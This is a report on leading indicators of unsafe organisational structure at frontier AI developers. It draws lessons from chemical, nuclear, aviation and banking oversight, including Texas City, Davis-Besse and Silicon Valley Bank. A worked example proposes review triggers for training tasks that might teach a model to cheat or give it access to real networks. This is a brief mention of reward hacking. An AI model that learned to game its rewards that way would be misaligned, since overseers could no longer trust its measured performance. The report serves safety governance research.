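# Leading indicators of unsafe organisational structure at frontier AI developers

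## What is a leading indicator, and what makes an organisation's structure unsafe?

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before a failure and prompts people to act while they can still prevent it. A lagging indicator, such as a count of accidents, measures harm or failure that has already happened. Regulators and engineers have looked for leading indicators in chemical plants, nuclear power stations, aviation and banking for decades, because inquiries into disasters often find that the organisation was weak long before it failed. People have now begun to look for them at frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. These companies are few and young, and they have little accident history from which to learn the warning signs.

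Organisational structure is the lasting arrangement of incentives, staff and resources, decision rights and reporting lines in a company. Decision rights determine who may approve, delay, stop or override a training run, a model's internal use or its release. A structure is unsafe when the people responsible for controlling a hazard lack the motive, time, authority or information to do so. A company with an unsafe structure can operate for years without harming anyone, so the number of past accidents is a poor guide to whether its structure is safe.

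### Leading or lagging depends on the outcome

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives influential definitions of leading and lagging indicators. In the guide, leading indicators come from routine checks that key activities happen as intended, while lagging indicators come from incidents that expose a weakness, including near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

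*Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) showed that these definitions do not cleanly separate real measurements into leading and lagging indicators. For example, a plant's managers can count the alarm tests completed on schedule, the alarms that failed in those tests, and the alarms that failed during a real emergency. A failure in a test is a leading indicator under the guide's definition, because a routine check found it. But one of the guide's examples lists alarm failures "either in use or during testing" as lagging indicators, because a safeguard had already stopped working.

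An indicator is "leading" with respect to a stated failure, so the same indicator can lead one event and lag another without contradiction. A failed alarm test comes after the lapse in maintenance that let the alarm deteriorate, but before the fire that the alarm should have signalled. In an AI company, a growing queue of unfinished safety reviews may come after a hiring freeze but before the release of a model with a hazard that nobody examined.

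Hopkins concluded that the labels matter little and that companies should simply measure how well their controls work. His rule, which is more useful than either definition, is to count the bad event itself if it happens often enough to give a rate, and otherwise to count the closest precursor that does. A whole industry may have enough deaths for an annual rate, for example, while a single site goes many years without any. There are only a handful of frontier developers and no annual rate of catastrophes, so measurement has to start with much earlier precursors. Incident counts also need to be adjusted for exposure, the amount of hazardous activity a developer carries out. A developer that trains and runs more models has more chances to fail, so its raw count will look worse than that of a smaller, more careless rival.

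IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, cautions that leading metrics are proactive but "not predictive of the future". Researchers have to demonstrate case by case that an indicator has predictive validity, which is the degree to which it forecasts later failures. A warning also does not help if nobody has to respond to it, so a usable indicator needs a trigger, which is a value fixed in advance at which a named person must take a specified action.

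### Structure, culture and the model itself

Safety culture is an organisation's shared beliefs and habits about risk. If a reviewer keeps quiet because colleagues who object lose standing, the problem is cultural. A structural problem would be a reviewer who reports to the head of product and earns a bonus when the product ships on time, and hiring braver people would not remove it. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) makes a similar distinction. Its "safety control structure" consists of assigned responsibilities, the actions available to each person and the feedback they receive, while culture is the set of values on which people act.

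An observer can check reporting lines, pay terms and voting rules in documents, but has to learn about beliefs through surveys and interviews, in which employees may have reasons to be tactful. But structure and beliefs are not independent. One risk Leveson lists for NASA's safety approvals is that waivers of the technical requirements become routine. If that happened, every signature would still be in place and the organisation chart would look the same. A useful structural indicator therefore measures how an arrangement is used, such as how many waivers engineers requested and how many they were refused, as well as whether it exists on paper.

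Technical safety is a separate matter, concerning whether the model and the software around it behave acceptably. Developers assess it with benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and similar tests. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that good results on such tests are necessary but cannot establish safety by themselves, because accidents can happen when every component works to specification. They support this with analogies to past disasters and examples of ordinary automated decision-making. They have no data from inside frontier developers and reject questions about hypothetical future AI, so they lend only indirect support to worries about catastrophic accidents. Their central point hardly depends on the analogies, though, because a test result protects people only if the test was run on the version the company deploys and someone who read the result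 had the power to act on it.

### Why structure should show trouble early

Four bodies of work explain why an organisation might deteriorate visibly before it fails. The oldest is that of the British sociologist Barry Turner, who in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) examined public inquiries into three major disasters. He found that the disasters had features in common, including rigid institutional beliefs, decoy problems that drew attention away from the real one, and neglect of outside complaints. He called the time when such features accumulate the "incubation period".

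Problems built up at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, long before the gas release of 1984. As Leveson recounts, the plant was losing money, and the company ordered savings without asking how they would affect safety. The people running the plant cut maintenance, left critical posts empty when someone called in sick, and switched off the refrigeration that kept the stored chemical at a safe temperature. They also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so it could no longer give early warning. Two years before the release, auditors had recorded most of the practices that led directly to it. Nobody at Union Carbide made sure that the plant corrected them, and nobody fixed the hazardous operation after a similar accident killed one person the year before.

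The psychologist James Reason called such weaknesses latent conditions. They are flaws that designers and managers create well in advance and that lie dormant until a slip at the controls, an "active failure", sets them off. In his picture, which HSE borrows, each safeguard is a barrier with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in successive barriers line up. A single hole usually does no harm that day, so there is little urgency about closing it. Kroll and colleagues object that the holes in this picture are random. Bhopal suggests they are right, because one order to save money weakened maintenance, staffing and refrigeration together. If a budget decision can open holes in every barrier at once, it is better to monitor the decision than any single barrier.

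*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) tries to explain why organisations drift towards unsafe operation. People have some freedom in how they do their jobs, and they experiment within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for ways to reduce effort, so many small variations in how people work add up to a drift towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter this drift, but only while they continue.

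Layers of protection make the drift harder to see. When several safeguards cover the same hazard, breaching one has no immediate effect, and whether one person's shortcut is dangerous depends on the shortcuts other people are taking. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, each trying to save time or money within its own remit, and none could see the combined result. Simulations in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduce the drift he described, which shows that his account is coherent. They are weak evidence that real companies behave this way, because the modellers built in the pressures he had proposed.

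Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986, describes how people's judgement of acceptable risk can shift. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time they analysed it, judged it acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made the next exception easier to grant. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Leveson adds that, years before the accident, tests had disproved the assumption that the seals would back each other up, but the correction never reached the database at the NASA centre where officials made the launch decision.

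Turner's work is a reason to track complaints, Rasmussen's to track cost pressure and shrinking safety margins, and Vaughan's to count exceptions. These accounts mostly started from disasters and worked backwards, which weakens them as evidence. Many companies cut maintenance and ignore complaints without killing anyone, and a study that leaves those companies out cannot show how much these signs raise the odds of disaster. Leveson concedes that warning signs may look like noise until after an accident. The theories give good reason to look at structure, but testing whether a given measurement predicts anything requires comparisons that include companies where nothing happened.

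### Accidents that no organisation chart prevents

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more basic objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Some systems are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody anticipated, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that in such systems small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, however well people run them. Additional safeguards may not help, because they add parts and therefore interactions. He also thought that complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise when something unexpected happens, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and he did not believe that one organisation could provide both.

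Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, responded by studying organisations that, on Perrow's account, should have had many accidents but had few. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their examples came from aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. Carriers had a strict hierarchy in routine periods, but when the deck was busy, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could halt flight operations. Central control and local discretion could coexist after all, but this required constant training and much duplicated effort.

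That reply is only partly reassuring for an AI developer. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, as Turner had chosen ones with terrible records, so its sample cannot show how many others did the same things and failed. A navy also does not lose customers to faster rivals, and it can pay for spare capacity that a company in a race may regard as waste. However, Kroll and colleagues observe that people knew of the hazards before the famous disasters, including Three Mile Island, and did not act on them. If they are right, a large share of the accidents that seem to fit Perrow's theory are ordinary failures to respond. Perrow's argument would then limit how much assurance a developer can take from clean indicators, but the indicators would still be worth collecting.

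### From an assumption to a trigger

Leveson bases her method for finding indicators on the observation that every safety case rests on assumptions, and that accidents tend to follow when an assumption was wrong from the start or has stopped being true. She therefore defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that someone must act.

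The analyst begins by naming the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then maps the control structure, recording who is responsible for keeping the system out of each hazardous state, what that person can do, and what feedback they receive. For every control, the analyst asks how it could go wrong. Someone may omit the action, take it when it is unsafe, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The answers show which assumptions safety depends on. Leveson sorts these assumptions into six groups: the hazards and their causes, the effectiveness of the controls, the way people will operate the system and its surroundings, the development process, the organisation's own control structure, and the risk assessment itself.

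Leveson asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the life of the system, rather than how probable the failure is, because for new technology and human behaviour that number is usually guesswork. If it could fail, the analyst writes down the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and the planned response if it no longer holds. Agreeing on the response beforehand matters because people under pressure find reasons to dismiss bad news. For the same reason, Leveson suggests that an independent group, rather than the project's managers, may have to do the checking and responding.

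Her worked example is the authority that NASA created to approve safety decisions after losing the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The arrangement was based on the assumption that engineers would submit to independent review. If reviews took too long, engineers might start to work around them. Rising review times are therefore a leading indicator, and the response is to find out why they are rising and redesign the process.

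The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Companies train models partly by setting them large numbers of tasks and rewarding success. Suppose an automatic filter flags tasks that might teach a model something dangerous, for instance by rewarding it for cheating or giving it access to real computer networks. Suppose also that safety staff, the employees whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's models, must clear each flagged task. The assumption is that staff review every flagged task before it is used. The table turns this assumption into indicators with illustrative thresholds.

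| What must hold | Indicator | Data source | Trigger and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flagged task enters training without review | Flagged tasks in a run that have no signed review | Daily match of the run's task list against review records | One case: the head of safety suspends that set of tasks and investigates the same day |
| Reviewers can keep up | Expected wait for a newly flagged task | Weekly count of tasks in the queue and of completed reviews | More than five working days: the head of training cuts the intake of new tasks |
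| The filter flags what it should | Share of unflagged tasks that a second reviewer would have flagged | Monthly random sample of unflagged tasks | More than 2%: the filter's owner tightens it and screens earlier tasks again |

Suppose the filter flags 400 tasks a week and the reviewers can clear 350. The queue grows by 50 a week, and after seven weeks it holds 350 tasks, a full week's work. From then on, a newly flagged task waits more than five working days, which sets off the trigger. Even if nobody has skipped a review yet, there is pressure to skip one, and the head of training can relieve it before anyone does. The length of the queue is a leading indicator because it grows before anyone skips a review, and a skipped review comes before any harm an unreviewed task might do.

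The last row is meant to prevent a repeat of the Bhopal alarm problem. An engineer who makes the filter less sensitive will shorten the queue and improve the figures in the rows above, but increase the danger. Reviewers who give each task half the attention have a similar effect. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its meaning once people are rewarded for its value, and this applies to internal safety figures as much as to sales targets.

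There is little evidence on how well the method works. At a drinking-water plant, researchers who used an extension of it identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff adopted 14, which shows that they found the results useful but not that the plant became safer. Leveson describes her own experience with the method as anecdotal. The usual alternative is to collect whatever is easy to count, but the shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month before the loss of Columbia, and by her account none of them helped to predict it.

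Leveson also doubts that a few general indicators can serve a whole industry, which makes it difficult to compare AI companies. In her view, indicators transfer only as far as the hazards and control structures are alike. A waiting time that signals trouble at one developer may be harmless at another with a different review process. Leveson expects that some indicators of management can serve every refinery that one company owns, but that companies using the same design of drilling rig may still need different ones because they manage and operate it differently. A comparison of AI developers therefore has to start from how each has arranged its controls, including what it promises in its safety framework (the published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached).

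### Safety failure, financial failure and the four families of signs

An indicator needs a stated outcome, and the two relevant outcomes for an AI developer are safety failure and financial failure. A safety failure occurs when the company's models, or its loss of control over them, cause serious harm to people, property or public security, whether during training, during internal use or after release. A financial failure occurs when the company can no longer meet its obligations, or survives only through a rescue or a forced sale.

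The same organisational structure can lead to both accidents and financial failure. At Bhopal, money ran short first, and the cost-cutting that followed removed the safeguards. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. If an AI developer's funding depends on releasing a stronger model by a certain date, financial pressure can lead it to shorten testing, and an accident can drive away the customers and investors it relies on. But a company may also prosper for a long time despite being careless, or run out of money because it was careful and waited. A study that combined both kinds of failure would therefore risk counting caution as a defect.

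Rasmussen and Leveson share an idea of control that suggests where to look for signs of either. Whoever controls a hazard needs a goal that favours safety, the capacity to do the work, the power to act, and accurate information about what is happening. In a company, these needs correspond to four families of signs. Incentives include bonuses, penalties and the terms on which investors supply money. Safety staffing covers the number of safety staff and their seniority, tenure and workload. Decision rights cover who can halt a training run or a release, and whether that person has ever done so. The handling of warnings covers what happens from when an employee raises a concern, or a test reveals a problem, until someone with authority responds. A weakness in one family can cancel a strength in another. For example, a safety chief's unquestioned right to stop a release offers little protection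 if the test results arrive a week after the launch.

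## How do other high-stakes sectors use organisational indicators?

Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors, aircraft manufacturers and banks all try to notice when an organisation is losing control of its hazards. The sectors differ in who takes the measurements, who sees them, and what someone must do about a bad result. Each sector has had a failure in which nobody acted on warning signs in time. Those failures are a better guide to what an AI developer would need than the sectors' rulebooks are.

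### Two indicators for each control

HSE wrote its guide for chemical plants jointly with the Chemical Industries Association, after an investigation into accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. Companies do not have to follow the guide, but inspectors may refer to it as an example of good practice, and HSE still offers it. The method is for companies that already have safety procedures and want to know whether those procedures work. HSE had noticed that major accidents often surprised senior managers, who had sincerely believed the controls were working.

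The method has six steps. First, the company appoints someone to champion the indicators and involves senior managers, who will be the main users of the information. Second, it decides whether to measure the whole company, a site or a single installation, and lists the accidents that could happen there. Third, it identifies the controls that prevent each accident, describes what each control should achieve, and sets a lagging indicator to show whether the control is achieving it. Fourth, it picks out the parts of each control that must work every time or that tend to deteriorate, and sets a leading indicator for each part. Fifth, it collects and reports the figures. Sixth, it reviews every few years whether the indicators still reflect the main risks.

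HSE calls the pairing of leading and lagging indicators "dual assurance". For example, a storage tank could fail because a part wears out, and a programme of inspection and maintenance is meant to prevent this. The lagging indicator is the number of times safety-critical equipment breaks down through wear. The leading indicator could be the percentage of safety-critical equipment that staff inspected on schedule. Together they show whether people are doing the work and whether it is having the intended effect.

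Each leading indicator also needs a "tolerance", the level of deviation that must trigger a report to senior managers. For example, a company may require staff to complete every inspection on time or accept some slippage. HSE wants the management team, not the person responsible for the activity, to set the tolerance, so that managers decide beforehand when they will intervene.

The two indicators will sometimes conflict. If staff carry out every inspection on time but equipment keeps breaking down, the inspections are probably the wrong ones. If staff miss inspections but nothing breaks, HSE suggests that the company may be measuring something too far removed from the control that matters. For example, a plant might track how many workers have completed induction training when safety depends on their competence in one particular process.

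Managers should be slow to accept that explanation where failures are rare. Suppose neglecting a control leads to one failure every two years on average, and failures occur independently. The chance of a year without a failure is then e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 61%. In most years, the managers would see missed inspections but no failures, and could wrongly conclude that the inspections did not matter. A frontier AI developer would be especially prone to this mistake because it has few serious failures to count.

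HSE also advises large companies to report a few indicators to senior managers on a single sheet, because they are busy and soon lose interest in a long list. In its traffic-light scheme, a company is rated red on a control if any of its sites is red, whereas an average could hide a dangerous site among several good ones.

Companies themselves reported the benefits that HSE lists, such as greater confidence that risks are under control. These reports do not show that plants using the method have fewer accidents.

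### What a good injury rate hid at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit after maintenance at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid in the tower when the actual level was 158 feet. The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, found in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that managers had known before the restart that the level instrument was faulty.

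BP's main safety measure was a poor guide to process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. The company tracked recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. This rate excluded deaths and mostly reflected slips, falls and other accidents that hurt one person at a time, whereas process safety depends on things like the condition of pipes and valves.

The bonus plan at BP's Texas City refinery reinforced the mistake. Cost measures made up 50% of the total and safety 10%, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. The refinery's process safety group tracked better indicators, including overdue safety actions, equipment inspections and tests of relief valves, but BP left them out of the bonus plan, the refinery's performance contract and its managers' personal contracts.

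In March 2004 a pipe ruptured at BP's Texas City refinery and started a fire that caused $30 million of damage, and in May a contractor died in a fall. In July the refinery's managers told the visiting head of BP's refining and marketing business that they had achieved their "best ever" injury rate. In August the process safety manager told colleagues that Texas City accounted for $136 million of process safety losses so far that year, over 90% of the total for all BP's refineries. In September hot water and steam killed two more workers.

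Earlier warnings came in 2002, when the refinery's new director commissioned a study of its condition. The study, which was shared with executives in London, reported more than 80 leaks of oil and gas products in 2000 and 2001, many overdue inspections and serious concern about a major accident. A second inquiry that year attributed the refinery's condition to a decade of cuts. Total maintenance spending had fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999. BP spent more on maintenance in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. In 2004 managers adopted a target to cut maintenance spending by 25% because a benchmarking firm, whose comparisons did not include process safety, had found that Texas City spent more than comparable refineries.

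Three of BP's own engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, warned in a 2004 article about the Grangemouth accidents that time lost to injuries was a poor guide to process safety. The CSB found that a number of managers, including executives, had little awareness of those lessons.

At the CSB's urging, BP also appointed an outside panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. Part of the problem was that staff combined the refineries' figures at each level of reporting, so the figures that formally reached the head of the refining business no longer showed how any particular refinery was doing. The 2004 annual safety report to BP's chief executive praised "real advancements" and did not mention the three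 deaths at Texas City.

The federal workplace regulator, OSHA, made a similar error. According to the trade magazine *EHS Today*, CSB found that OSHA had concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, and so paid less attention to rare catastrophes. Reliance on injury rates, a misleading indicator, had therefore weakened both the company's own oversight and OSHA's.

The panel examined all five of BP's US refineries and found serious weaknesses in process safety at every one, including tolerance of dangerous departures from procedure. Only Texas City had suffered a disaster on this scale. The weaknesses were worth correcting, but they did not by themselves distinguish the refinery that would explode from the others. This history therefore does not prove that overdue inspections and spending cuts predict explosions. Establishing whether such measures have any predictive validity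 would require statistical analysis of many more sites.

An AI developer could repeat BP's error by judging its safety from the harms that are easiest to count, such as the offensive or inaccurate answers that users report. A developer can reduce these month after month while its controls on dangerous capabilities deteriorate, because different people and procedures deal with the two problems.

### An industry standard in four tiers

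After Texas City, CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a common set of indicators. The result was API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, which sorts indicators into four tiers. In testimony about the standard, Keim said that companies can compare themselves only if everyone defines an indicator the same way. Keim also presented the tiers as a pyramid, in which the standard defines the indicators in the upper two and each company defines its own in the lower two.

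| Tier | What it counts | Who defines it | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with more serious consequences | The standard | The public |
| 2 | Releases with less serious consequences | The standard | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Each company | Managers of the facility |
| 4 | Operating discipline and the performance of management systems | Each company | Managers of the facility |

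The pyramid depends on the idea that small events warn of large ones. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, treats a rise in low-consequence events as a possible sign that a serious one is imminent. This is plausible only if small and large events share causes. A worker's sprained ankle has little to do with a corroded pipe, which is why injury rates failed as a warning at Texas City. A small leak and a large one may both come from poor maintenance, so the standard at least counts relevant events.

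Its weakness is that outsiders see only the upper two tiers, which are lagging indicators. Companies keep the leading indicators internal, and publishing them would not allow a simple comparison because each company defines its own. These measures are the closest to the organisation's own controls and the hardest to standardise. Leveson foresaw this difficulty for any industry-wide set of indicators.

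How the industry wrote the standard also matters. CSB had wanted labour, government, environmental groups and independent experts to take part, but the three unions on the drafting committee withdrew in August 2009. The board noted in its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) that the committee had lacked regulators, community leaders and environmental groups. It still accepted the standard as an adequate alternative to what it had requested fifteen years earlier. AI developers that write their own indicators can expect the same question about who took part.

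### Nuclear power: colours that determine the response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides much more of its response in advance. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, each plant's operator reports a set of indicators every quarter, and NRC inspectors separately assess any problems they find. Each result is rated green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern.

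One indicator counts unplanned "scrams", or sudden reactor shutdowns. The operator multiplies the number of scrams in the past four quarters by 7,000, then divides by the number of hours the reactor was running, because a reactor that runs longer has more chances to scram. A plant with four scrams in 8,000 hours scores 4 × 7,000 / 8,000 = 3.5. The indicator turns white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25, so this plant is white.

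For many inspection findings, NRC staff estimate how much the problem increased the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. A finding is green if the increase is less than one in a million. Each factor of ten above that moves the finding up by one colour, so an increase of more than one in ten thousand is red. Staff can therefore compare problems as different as a late pump test and a badly written emergency procedure, though the result depends on how well the analysts have modelled the plant.

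The NRC then combines the colours in its action matrix, outlined below, so both it and the plant operator know what will happen next.

| Results at the plant | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| All green | Carries out routine inspections and leaves the operator to correct minor problems |
| One or two whites | Sends inspectors to check that the operator has found the cause and corrected it |
| A yellow, or several whites in related areas | Inspects more widely and looks for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant |
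| A red, several yellows, or poor results that persist | Examines the whole organisation, including its safety culture, and may order changes |
| Unacceptable performance overall | Does not allow the plant to operate |

As results worsen, more senior NRC officials take charge of the case. The operator knows this beforehand, so neither side has to negotiate during a crisis over whether a bad result justifies an inspection.

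The NRC also monitors three "cross-cutting areas": human performance, how well the operator finds and fixes problems, and whether employees feel free to raise concerns. These come closest to measuring the organisation itself. When inspectors find a faulty valve, for example, they also record whether the cause lay in one of these areas. If many findings over a year share a cause, the NRC asks the operator to address it, so even small equipment problems can contribute to a judgement about management.

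In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a hole in the reactor's steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and, over several years, eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurised water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the top of the vessel.

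The plant's indicators had been green. The NRC had an indicator for cooling-water leaks, but it responded only to leaks much larger than this one. There was plenty of other evidence. Staff had seen boric acid on the lid during successive refuelling shutdowns and had not removed all of it. When rust-coloured particles kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors, staff changed the filters more often. Managers had repeatedly postponed cutting the openings that would have let people inspect and clean the lid properly.

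None of these facts had its own indicator. The engineers had assumed that boric acid on a hot lid would stay dry and do little harm, and Leveson would have derived an indicator from this kind of assumption. If someone had written the assumption down and asked what they would see if it were false, rust in the filters would have been a good answer.

In 2001 the NRC became concerned about cracked nozzles at reactors of this type and asked operators to inspect them by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency agreed to let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The action matrix did not cover this decision, so the agency had to weigh the risk of an accident against the certain cost of a shutdown. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the operator's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

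The NRC later classed the corrosion as a red finding, and in 2006 it revised the cross-cutting areas to cover safety culture more directly. However, a pattern of problems in a cross-cutting area does not by itself change a plant's place in the matrix. The most informative measures of the organisation have the least automatic effect, partly because inspectors must use judgement to apply them and operators can dispute the result.

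### Aviation: when the company employs the regulator's eyes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing to appoint some of its own employees to check, on the agency's behalf, that aircraft meet FAA rules. These employees know the aircraft in detail, and the FAA does not have enough staff to do all the checking itself. They can also tell the regulator what is happening inside the company, provided they can report problems without retaliation.

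After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress required the FAA to convene independent experts to examine this arrangement and the safety culture around it. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, reviewed employee surveys and conducted over 250 interviews before publishing its findings in February 2024. It was asked to assess the organisation, not to explain particular accidents such as the one in January 2024, when part of a 737 MAX's fuselage blew out in flight.

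Boeing had a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, reporting concerns and measuring whether the company is controlling its risks. The panel found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently. Procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which confused people. Employees at all levels knew little about the company's safety metrics, and struggled to distinguish the various ways of measuring safety or explain what each was for. Metrics that employees do not recognise are unlikely to change what anyone does.

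The panel also looked at pressure on the staff who act for the FAA. Boeing had reorganised their reporting lines to give managers of aircraft programmes fewer chances to interfere. The panel thought this was an improvement but found that it still allowed retaliation, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first in a downturn. An employee with an independent reporting line may therefore still be punished a year after delaying a certificate.

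Interviews and surveys cannot show how often managers retaliated, and the panel did not compare Boeing systematically with a rival. But the opportunity to retaliate comes from the company's structure. A regulator can find out who sets an employee's salary and who draws up the ranking without having to prove that anybody has abused that power. Such checks take much less work than an inquiry into motives, and a company can correct the arrangement before anyone suffers from it.

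### Banking: a grade for management

American bank supervisors rate management itself. Under the CAMELS system, examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give an overall score, which is not an average of the six. The agencies' 1996 rules require examiners to give special consideration to management when they decide the overall score.

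The management component measures how well a bank's directors and executives identify, monitor and control its risks. Examiners consider whether internal audits are adequate, whether one person dominates decisions, whether successors are available for important posts and whether pay is reasonable. They also consider how the bank responds to criticism from auditors and supervisors. These factors largely overlap with the four families of signs at an AI developer. Examiners can read internal documents and question staff before they score the bank. The scores are confidential, which may make bankers more candid but prevents depositors and investors from acting on them.

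Supervisors can also issue formal findings that require a bank to correct a specific weakness, with more urgent findings for serious weaknesses. If the bank does not comply, they can take enforcement action. Supervisors largely use their own judgement to decide how quickly to do so, which proved important at Silicon Valley Bank.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and the bank failed the next morning.

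The Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank seven weeks after the bank failed. Organisational signs had been visible for months before the failure. The chief risk officer gave up the role in April 2022 and no successor was in post until around the end of the year, so the job was empty for most of the period when interest rates were rising fastest. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, and not on any measure of risk. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks.

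The bank also had a limit on how much a change in interest rates could reduce its value, and it had exceeded that limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed its model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. This lowered the calculated risk, although the bank still held the same bonds. Raising the alarm temperature at Bhopal had a similar effect. Both cases show why the person whose performance an indicator measures should not control how it is calculated.

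The supervisors saw much of this. In 2022 they criticised the board's oversight, the risk management programme and the internal audit, and lowered the bank's governance rating. They also began preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to improve, but had not issued it when the bank failed. The review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how serious the problems were, and had taken too long to act once they did. It attributed some of the delay to a change in the Federal Reserve's approach that made staff feel they needed more evidence before acting.

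This review draws on confidential ratings and correspondence that outsiders seldom see. But it is weaker as evidence because the people who wrote it worked for the institution they were assessing and already knew the outcome. Other banks with vacancies, open findings and bond losses in 2022 survived. The case shows that the signs can be available a year ahead without causing anyone to act.

### A trigger, an owner and a supervisor with access

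These four systems measure very different things, but each includes, in some form, a trigger, an owner who must respond to it, and a supervisor who can see inside the company. HSE's tolerances and the NRC's colours are triggers, and a bank examiner's formal finding serves a similar purpose, though it relies more on judgement. The owner may be a plant's management team or the directors to whom a supervisor addresses a criticism. NRC inspectors work full time at reactor sites, and bank examiners can demand internal records. The FAA relies on Boeing's employees for access, which is a more fragile arrangement.

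The failures happened where one of these elements was missing or had no practical effect. Texas City had process safety figures, but they didn't affect anyone's contract or bonus, so managers had little reason to take responsibility for them. Davis-Besse had evidence of corrosion but no trigger for acting on it. Boeing's arrangement gave the regulator representatives inside the company, but Boeing controlled their pay. Silicon Valley Bank had people responsible for its problems and a supervisor with excellent access, but neither had to act by a set date.

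Frontier AI developers have parts of such a system. Their safety frameworks contain triggers, but these mostly concern what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. They seldom set thresholds for the company itself, such as how many safety fixes may be overdue or how many weeks a senior safety post may stay empty. Developers also write their own thresholds and can revise them. Some frameworks name the person or committee who decides when a model crosses a threshold, but nobody has that role for organisational indicators that have not been adopted.

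The largest gap is the lack of a supervisor with access to developers. No public authority keeps resident inspectors at a frontier developer or regularly grades its management, and the disclosure laws that now apply to some developers mainly require them to publish or report information. A developer could already adopt organisational triggers and name the people responsible for them without any new law. Access is harder to supply voluntarily, because a company that invites outside evaluators can also decide what they see and when to stop inviting them.

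## Have organisational indicators predicted failure where they were tested?

Measuring how well warning signs predict failure requires a comparison with organisations that stayed safe, so the cases of Texas City, Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank cannot show it. Nobody has made such a comparison for frontier AI developers. The best tests come from ordinary workplaces, nuclear plants, hospitals and banks. In those tests, staffing levels and the rank of a bank's risk managers predicted failure fairly well, employee surveys less well, and commercial governance ratings badly.

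### Do bad survey results come before injuries or after them?

"Safety climate" is how employees perceive their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. A survey might ask whether managers put safety ahead of production. Many companies treat the answers as an early warning, but Cooper and Phillips noted in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) that researchers had struggled for 25 years to find evidence linking climate to safety performance.

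Part of the difficulty was that many studies surveyed employees and then counted injuries from the months before the survey. People who have just seen a colleague hurt may think less of their employer, so the injuries could have produced the bad survey results (reverse causation).

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separately pooled studies that measured safety climate first and studies that measured injuries first. In 11 studies that measured a group's climate first, the correlation with later injuries was −0.24. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect one in which injuries fall as climate improves. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.24 would give a group in the worse half for climate about a 58% chance of being in the worse half for later injuries, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

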